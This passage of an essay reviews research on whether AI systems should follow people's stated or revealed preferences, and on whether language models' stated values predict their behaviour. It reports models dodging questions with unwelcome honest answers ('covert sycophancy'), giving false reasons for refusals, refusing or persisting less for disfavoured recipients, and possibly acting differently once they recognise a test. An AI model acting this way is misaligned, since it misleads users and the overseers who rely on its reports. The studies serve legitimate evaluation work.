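Participants were poor at judging which kind of information would produce the more accurate agent. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance. But if many of the wins were due to luck, nobody could have done much better. Always picking the choice-based agent would have been right 46 / (46 + 28), or 62%, of the time. Participants' forecasts are better evidence that they misjudged the agents. Those who picked the prompt-based agent expected it to do better, but on average it did worse for them, while those who picked the choice-based agent were right on average but greatly overestimated its advantage.

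Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the prompt and the choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. By the calculation above, the choices were right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts, so Claude more often followed the slightly less accurate source. A designer who supplies both without saying which has priority leaves that decision to the model's training.

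### What lottery choices show about moral values

Ellis and Huang scored the agents against later choices, which favours agents given past choices if people repeat their mistakes. Ben, for example, stays up watching television and regrets it. His past evenings would predict his next ones better than a prompt saying that he wants to be in bed by eleven, but an agent that followed his past evenings would keep him up. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when they give in to temptation or try to look good.

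The lotteries affected only the participants' own money, and everything relevant was on the screen. The choices therefore show how someone weighs a larger prize against a better chance of winning, but not how much that person cares about other people, what they would refuse to do at any price, or whether they want a rule that treats everyone equally.

Suppose Anna's agent could get her a refund by claiming that she was ill. Neither her lottery choices nor her train bookings show whether she would want that, but she could settle it by writing "Don't lie for me". People can often state a limit like this in a few words, even if it has never affected a recorded choice. Researchers could test whether choices also convey moral values better than prompts do by repeating the experiment with choices that affect others, such as Andreoni and Miller's divisions of tokens between two students.

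### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table compares the engagement ranking with the most recent tweets.

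| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweets expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked for engagement than when the most recent come first. A designer who looked only at behaviour would conclude that users preferred the engagement ranking, but users said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the most recent ones. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the platform amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

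The conflict is limited to politics, since users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. Milli and colleagues didn't record which of these tweets each person would have clicked on, so they compared what people said with a ranking designed to attract engagement. Some users may have said they didn't want angry tweets because that seemed the better answer. But users also reported that the ranking's political tweets made them angrier (by 0.37 standard deviations), which is a plausible reason not to want them.

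Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement, there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to show.

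In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The tie-break also added a standard, that less hostility is better, which came from neither the clicks nor the survey answers.

Past choices did better with the lotteries, where people compared two options with money at stake. On Twitter, lingering on a tweet counted as engagement, although someone can linger without deciding anything. Behaviour is therefore a better guide when it comes from a deliberate choice.

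### The case against preferences as the target

Both studies assume that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences and differ only on how to find them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this assumption "preferentist" and argue that it is wrong for systems with broad uses.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that a ranking of preferences leaves these out. Their example is someone who puts their career before their relationships. The choices look the same whether they come from ambition or from social pressure, but a good adviser would respond differently in each case. A reward model also gives every option a score, so it ranks options that a person may find impossible to compare.

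Preferences change too, and people adapt them to what they can get. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that feedback data only record what people preferred when the data were collected. An AI system may also change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying preferences is the only test, we can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

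Combining many people's preferences can also hide how strongly each person holds them. Suppose 100 raters compare two jokes, and 90 find the first slightly funnier while 10 find it demeaning. The logit formula gives the first joke a lead of ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points, the same lead it would have if the 10 had only found it a little dull. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an answer would harm most.

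Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reinterpret what human feedback measures. Developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater can judge that one answer would help a beginner more without wanting it for themselves, so the choice is evidence about a standard for good answers. The researchers want AI systems to be aligned with that standard, following norms that suit their role and are negotiated by the people they affect. A good general assistant, for example, would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, leave hard choices to them, and refuse to harm others.

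Such an assistant would still learn each user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept matching an AI to a user's preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people readily trade one good for another. Anna's agent could therefore learn from her bookings how much extra she will pay for a train, but it would also follow a norm against lying, so it would not invent an illness.

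Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. The first figure partly reflects how they found the papers, since they started from work that cited four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback. The other two figures are harder to explain that way. They also quote a 2022 paper in which researchers acknowledged aligning GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers.

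Edelman and colleagues are equally critical of written rules. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI system told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Adding "be safe" after something goes wrong might make the system refuse to give any medical advice. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which also record why a value matters and how it relates to other values.

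In one such method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would pay attention to when deciding what to say to her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, because asking for a preference or a rule tends to produce slogans from each side. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

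### Replies

A defender of preferences can answer that critics define the word too narrowly, since people also have preferences about rules, about how others fare, and about what they themselves should want. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that agreement on "human preferences" as the target is partly verbal because the phrase is flexible. Some of the disagreement may be verbal for the same reason. But Edelman and colleagues reply that if only informed or unaddicted preferences count, someone has to decide what "informed" and "addicted" mean, and preferences alone can't settle that. Their reply is convincing, and it fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wants from their mistakes.

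Designers who replace preferences with norms still have to find out which norms people accept by asking or watching them, and people can flatter themselves, misread a question or change their minds. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that methods based on public participation need institutions for discussion, which some communities lack, so these methods could make existing inequalities worse.

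Others would fix some standards in advance. *Position* (2026) proposes a minimum set of properties that an AI system must never violate, and lets values differ beyond that. It acknowledges that this rules out many preferences people have. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) would build in rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity. If someone picks A over B and B over C, the system records a preference for A over C without asking. This reduces the number of questions, but it misses cases where the person would have picked C over A.

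People would accept some such rules more readily than others. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data for each rule separately. People corrected their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. A new experiment with 451 people supported the second, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for independence, the rule that lottery reversals like the one above break. Designers therefore have some support for building in transitivity, but little for treating those reversals as mistakes.

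The argument against treating preferences as the final target is strong for general assistants, but it rests mainly on examples and philosophy. Designers would benefit more if researchers built assistants with and without that target and asked users some weeks later which decisions they regretted.

### When a statement and a choice conflict

Suppose Anna writes in her prompt that an AI agent should book the train unless it costs a lot more than flying. On her last ten trips, the train cost about €40 more than the flight, and she flew seven times. Before following either the prompt or the past bookings, the agent or its designer can check four things and then ask her.

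| Step | Question | Evidence that the step helps |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Did anything depend on the answer or the choice? | Good for money, where people usually overstate what they would pay; mixed for moral dilemmas |
| Information | Did she know her options and their consequences? | Strong in logic, but the experiment by Yamin and colleagues tested AI models, not people |
| Stability | Would she say or choose the same again? | Good for finding unreliable answers, but a stable answer can still be a mistake |
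| Reflection | What does she change when she sees the conflict? | Mixed, and best for two rules of consistent choice |
| Asking | What does she want in this case? | Indirect |

Anna spent money on her bookings but not on writing her prompt, so the bookings are better evidence of what she will pay. They are weaker evidence of what she would choose after thinking about it. If she always clicks on the first result and the site lists flights first, her bookings reflect that habit rather than a considered choice, just as lingering on a tweet can.

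The agent should also check what she knew, what options she had, and whether she has changed her mind. For example, if strikes stopped the trains on four of the seven trips, only three flights conflict with her prompt.

If the conflict remains, the agent can show it to her and let her change the prompt, call the flights mistakes, or explain an exception. It should show her the actual bookings, because people in the choice blindness experiments often accepted a false account of what they had chosen. It should also word the question neutrally, since some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants may have gone along with whatever rule they saw.

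The best question is about a particular case, such as "Would you pay €40 more for this train?" Asking Anna whether to trust her prompt or her bookings would be less useful, because Ellis and Huang's participants were bad at making that judgement. Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments indirectly support asking, since people's corrections to a computer's inferences could improve predictions of their other choices.

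*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents in everyday life and work. Respondents often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision. They were responding to described scenarios, so their answers don't show how carefully people would check an agent's hundredth request for approval. An agent that asks too often may teach its user to click "yes" without reading, so it should save its questions for choices that are expensive or hard to reverse.

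Anna may also leave the conflict unresolved, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often did. The agent still has to book something. It could buy a refundable ticket and tell her which rule it followed, so that she can change the booking if it chose wrongly.

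## Testing whether an AI model's stated values predict its behaviour

Before giving Anna's AI travel agent access to her bank card, its designer might ask the underlying language model whether it would lie to get her a refund. The answer will probably be no. Researchers can test how reliable that answer is much as they test people's answers, by comparing it with what the model does.

Parts of this test are easier to run on a model than on a person. A researcher can ask a model about its values in one conversation and observe its behaviour in another that contains no record of the first, so the model can't act to match its earlier answer. The researcher can also repeat both steps thousands of times. But the result applies only to the version tested, because a new version may behave differently.

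It is harder to decide what counts as behaviour.

| Behaviour | Example | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking an action in a described scenario | Choosing between criticising a religious group and supporting it | Nothing |
| Choosing a task | Picking one of two questions to answer | The model has to answer it |
| Doing a task | Retrying a failed payment, or writing an essay | The payment or essay itself |

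The first kind is a hypothetical choice, because nobody carries out the action, although many papers call it a revealed preference. A study that compares a model's stated values with such choices therefore compares general statements with more specific ones.

### Values and actions in described scenarios

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The tested models rated their agreement with each value in each scenario and, in a separate task, picked one of the two actions. The researchers averaged the answers over eight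 wordings of each task.

The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. The gap looks larger on the paper's main measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. An invented example with 100 cases shows how both results can be true.

| | Picked the action for the value | Picked the action against it |
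|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | 77 | 8 |
| Disagreed with the value | 7 | 8 |

The statement and the action match in 85 of the 100 cases. Shen and colleagues calculated F1 for the rarer answer, disagreement, which here gives (2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 8 + 7), or 0.52. The same formula for agreement gives 0.91. Both 0.91 and 85% can make the statements seem more predictive than they are, because a model that chose its statements and actions at random, with the same totals, would match in about 74 cases.

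The mismatches also differed in direction. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed with a value but picked the action that expressed it. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with a value but picked the action that went against it.

Some mismatches may come from how the researchers labelled the actions. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, though most people would call it ordinary management. When people from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the actions and their explanations, they judged 88% of the actions correct. If about one action in eight doesn't express its value properly, labelling errors could account for much of a 14–19% mismatch rate. The study gives designers reason to doubt that a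 model's agreement with a broad value is enough to predict what it would choose in a particular case, but it doesn't measure the gap precisely.

### When a contradiction isn't one

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, with ten wordings of each. They then gave the models specific cases. In one, a nurse walks into a room, and the model has to say whether "she" or "he" spoke. The researchers compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often its specific choices followed it. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

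Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the specific cases were hypothetical too, so the experiment did not test revealed preferences. In some of the pairs, the two answers also don't conflict. In one, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the specific case involves sacrificing two. Someone can consistently accept the first and reject the second. In another, the model is asked whether people in general care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, then told that it is Peter and has to choose between Veronica and Flora, so the pair compares a belief about people with a guess about Peter.

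The nurse question is closer to a fair test, but it offers no neutral answer such as "they". It still suggests that a model can support a principle but not apply it to a case that doesn't mention it. A designer should therefore test such cases directly, after checking that the general answer implies one choice over the other.

### The same questionnaire for models and people

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same two tests. The first was Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire. For the second, they wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. They also recruited 55 Americans and analysed the answers of the 47 who passed attention checks.

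The importance models gave each of the ten values in the questionnaire correlated 0.32 with how often they chose actions expressing that value, compared with 0.41 for people. Both correlations were calculated across the ten values, whereas most correlations in studies of people are calculated across individuals. With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the difference between models and people means very little. Both sets of choices were hypothetical, so the human figure doesn't show how well values predict what people actually do.

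A clearer difference between the models and people is that the models made almost identical choices. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices. One explanation is that some of the actions were better advice for the person asking, and every model identified them. If two models choose the same actions, there is no difference in behaviour for a questionnaire to predict.

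### Letting models decline to choose

Forcing a model to choose can create a priority that it doesn't otherwise show. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in 24 models. Each model compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and then chose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings. In some versions, the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

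| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither part | Varied widely between models |
| When comparing values | Higher for most models |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers when comparing values raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. If a model has no settled priority between privacy and creativity, a forced answer may depend on the wording, and that arbitrary answer affects the whole ranking. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers, so the ranking used only comparisons where the model chose one value over the other.

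Excluding neutral answers makes a model's ranking of values unreliable when few other answers remain. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of them. The most decisive model therefore had about 62 usable comparisons, while a model that was neutral on 95% of the pairs would have had six. Some models also gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. The correlations near zero are therefore weak evidence that models act against their values, because in many cases the models hadn't chosen often enough to produce a reliable ranking.

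These results suggest that a model's stated priority is more informative when the model could have declined to state one. They don't show that the model would act on that priority if it could also decline to act, because the higher correlations came from dilemmas in which it had to choose.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This brought a few models' choices closer to their rankings, but it often made the match worse, including for the Claude models. A designer can't assume that a model will follow a list of 16 priorities just because it supplied the list.

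### Specific questions and separate conversations

People's intentions predict a particular act much better than their general attitudes do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is also true of 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Some questions measured broad personality traits, such as agreeableness. Others, based on the theory of planned behaviour, asked about the exact task, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game.

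The researchers ran each model in 54 settings that varied the instructions and the amount of randomness. They checked whether the model showed more of a behaviour in the settings where it reported a stronger attitude or intention. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in half the tests and in separate conversations in the rest.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
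|---|---|---|
| Reporting its confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with other people's answers | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The specific questions predicted behaviour far better than the personality traits, whose best correlations with the first three behaviours were 0.06 to 0.07. On the bias task, models gave more stereotyped responses in the settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this negative correlation, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They report an average correlation of 0.40 without the bias task and 0.25 with it.

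When models were asked about their intentions in one conversation and tested in another, their answers no longer predicted whether they would go along with others. Their stated intentions were fairly similar to those they gave when both steps shared a conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02), so the questions had apparently influenced what the models did next. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between stated intentions and behaviour in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

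An agent that books Anna's travel won't have just answered a questionnaire about honesty, so the results from separate conversations are the relevant ones. *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026) found that models varied greatly in how well their answers about privacy, helping others and sharing data fitted together. But the models answered all the questions in one continuous conversation, which limits what we can learn from the results about such an agent.

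Asking a model about a specific case doesn't always predict its behaviour better than asking about its values in general. In the medical experiment by Yamin and colleagues, the models' general statements about the costs of errors predicted their diagnoses poorly. When the researchers asked about the costs for particular patients, the answers matched between 28% and 60% of decisions. These answers were slightly better predictors than the general statements for two of the models, about the same for one, and worse for DeepSeek R1 (32% compared with 41%). The models usually said they gave more weight to avoiding a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, than their diagnoses implied.

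### Tasks that models have to perform

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies, and each model had to do the tasks it chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, two questions to answer, and two pieces of professional work. For the professional work, the researchers stopped each model after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs) without telling it in advance.

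Several models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. The researchers corrected for this by adding a weight for position to their Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a model picks question A over question B 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. The log odds of picking A are then 2.2 and 0. Their average, 1.1, is the preference for A, and half their difference, also 1.1, is the advantage of coming first. Without the position effect, the model would pick A about 75% of the time.

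The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Among the questions, almost every model most preferred a set that Wang and colleagues call "leisure", which they built from what models write when they can write anything. However, a language model worded those questions, while the rest came from users of the website Quora. The models also preferred well-written questions, so polished wording may explain some of the preference for leisure questions.

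The next table converts the published scores into the chance that a model would pick a question with a given feature over an otherwise similar question without it.

| Feature of the question | Chance that the model picks it |
|---|---|
| A good answer could help a lot | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | 14% |
| The question is obscene | 7% |

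All 20 models tended to avoid unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy" because a model that can avoid a question never has to flatter the person who asked it. A chatbot can rarely avoid a question, since most users ask one at a time, but an agent that decides which problems to investigate or report could often do so.

More capable models were also more consistent. They were less likely to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the correlation between capability and such cycles was −0.67 for the questions. Position bias may explain some of this, because a weak model that always picks the first option will produce cycles. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for professional work, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

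Wang and colleagues did not ask the models beforehand what they would choose, so the experiment can't show whether stated values predict these choices. The designer of such a test would need to check whether a model that says it values frankness still picks the question that doesn't require any. It is also unclear whether having to sort 160 words is bad for a model in the way that losing €30 is bad for Anna. Wang and colleagues avoid that question by using "preference" only for a stable tendency to choose.

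### Advice, persistence and quality of work

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared models' statements with their later behaviour. The researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models, which they do not name. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. In separate conversations, it then advised users or did work that would supposedly earn money for one of the recipients.

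| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions | Slightly higher for preferred recipients in two models, lower in one, no clear link in two |
| Success at tasks using web search and other tools | No effect found |

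Stated preferences predict advice very strongly, partly because the two questions are so similar. One asks which recipient the model prefers, and the other asks which one a user should choose. The differences in accuracy were below one percentage point. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The tests with tools covered only ten recipients per model, so they could have missed small effects.

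The refusals also give a reason to distrust models' explanations. Models sometimes said they refused because helping would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was the recipient. Slama and colleagues found this by comparing refusals across all 72 recipients, which a user who saw only one refusal couldn't have done.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether AI models do better work when it could bring about an outcome they prefer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, chose between outcomes such as a policy being adopted or lives being saved in a particular country. Scores fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, with a prompt saying that a sponsor would fund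 a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models compared the texts in pairs without seeing the prompts.

| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do excellent work, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
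| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure could easily be chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse texts and that the judges could detect the difference. The last row also shows that the outcome in the prompt could affect how well the models wrote. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. A strong trained aversion may therefore affect a model's work even if its finer ranking of countries or policies doesn't.

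The models may also not have believed that an essay would decide whether anyone lived. A commenter in *Do LLMs have desires*, an online discussion of the study, points out that it is hard to make a writing task realistic when lives depend on it. Someone replying agrees and adds that prompts that make the purpose more obvious would influence the models in other ways.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' stated preferences did correlate with their persistence. Researchers told models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often they tried again. Separately, they asked the models to rate how much they liked donating to each recipient. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are some of the most recent models in this research, and the correlations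 are as high as those between people's intentions and behaviour.

The two studies differ in their models and tasks, so we can't tell which difference matters. A model's preferences may affect whether it retries a failed payment more than how well it writes an essay, because training pushes it to write well every time. The risk for a designer is that a model could complete tasks competently but give up sooner on some people's requests.

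*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict their choices in the last round of several games with payoffs, where no later moves could affect the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn. Errors about the partner's earnings and the environment varied with the game and the model. A model's answers about self-interest may therefore be an especially poor guide to its choices.

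### Why statements and behaviour might differ

Wording affects a model's stated values more than its choices. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts, questionnaire scores varied by an average of 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for choices in scenarios. A designer who asks about values in only one wording may be measuring the effect of that wording. Averaging over several wordings reduces this problem, though it can't correct a bias that all the wordings share.

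*Role-play* can change what a model says about itself without changing how it behaves. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models short descriptions of characters to play, the models' self-reports usually became more consistent across conversations, but they still did not predict behaviour for any model. A travel company that tells its model to be "a scrupulously honest assistant" might therefore find that the model claims to be honest more consistently but does not handle refunds more honestly.

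In a different test of role-play, Huang and colleagues asked four models to identify the action that best fitted a given value. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average, but did slightly worse when they had to answer as a person who held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points. The researchers call this resistance to role-play. The models may also have been answering realistically, since a person who values achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option.

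*Recognising a test* could create a gap between a model's stated values and its behaviour, or hide one. If the model recognises the questionnaire as a test but not the task, it may give approved answers and then behave differently. If it recognises both, its answers and actions may match in the laboratory but diverge in ordinary use. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have guessed that the prompts came from researchers, and say it is unclear how this would have affected the results.

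Wang and colleagues think the problem is smaller in their experiments, because the models had to do the chosen task either way and the "right" choice was rarely obvious. This argument is convincing for tedious work, since avoiding it doesn't make a model look good, but less so for harmful or obscene questions, where a model could easily guess which choice its developer would approve of.

A model may also have no stable value to report. Kocielnik and colleagues found that going along with others did not carry over from one arrangement to the other, and no statement can predict behaviour that changes so easily with context. Researchers should measure how consistent the behaviour is before attributing a poor prediction to the model's statement.

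### Whether a model knows anything about itself

Even when a model's statements predict its behaviour, they may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared several ways of predicting what a model would do.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.24 |
| Its answers about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
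| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

Suppose Anna's neighbours described their own travel habits, and their answers predicted her trips better than hers did. We would conclude that her answers reflected the habits of people in her street more than her own. Combining several models' answers may also have cancelled out some random errors, which would favour the last row. But that doesn't explain why a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

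Larger models did not describe themselves noticeably better than smaller ones. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the training also changed the behaviour, so a developer who uses this method would need to test the model again.

A model's account of its own behaviour can be useful even if it is only a good guess about AI models in general. It is least useful for finding out whether one model has an unusual fault, because the account may reflect how models normally behave. A designer can check for this by testing whether the model's answers predict its behaviour better than other models' answers do.

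### Testing the travel agent

The designer of Anna's agent could ask the model, in several wordings, whether it would falsely claim that a customer was ill to get a refund. Then, in new conversations and without mentioning honesty, the designer could give it refund requests where that lie would work. Copies of real requests would be harder to recognise as a test than invented dilemmas, and using a simulated airline would prevent any false claim from reaching a real airline.

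The number of trials matters because lies may be rare. An agent that tells no lies in 100 trials could still lie about 3% of the time, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of telling none. If it handled 10,000 such requests a year, it could make 300 false claims. With no lies in 1,000 trials, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, or 30 false claims a year. The designer should also check a sample of real refunds after launch, and repeat the trials for each new version of the model.
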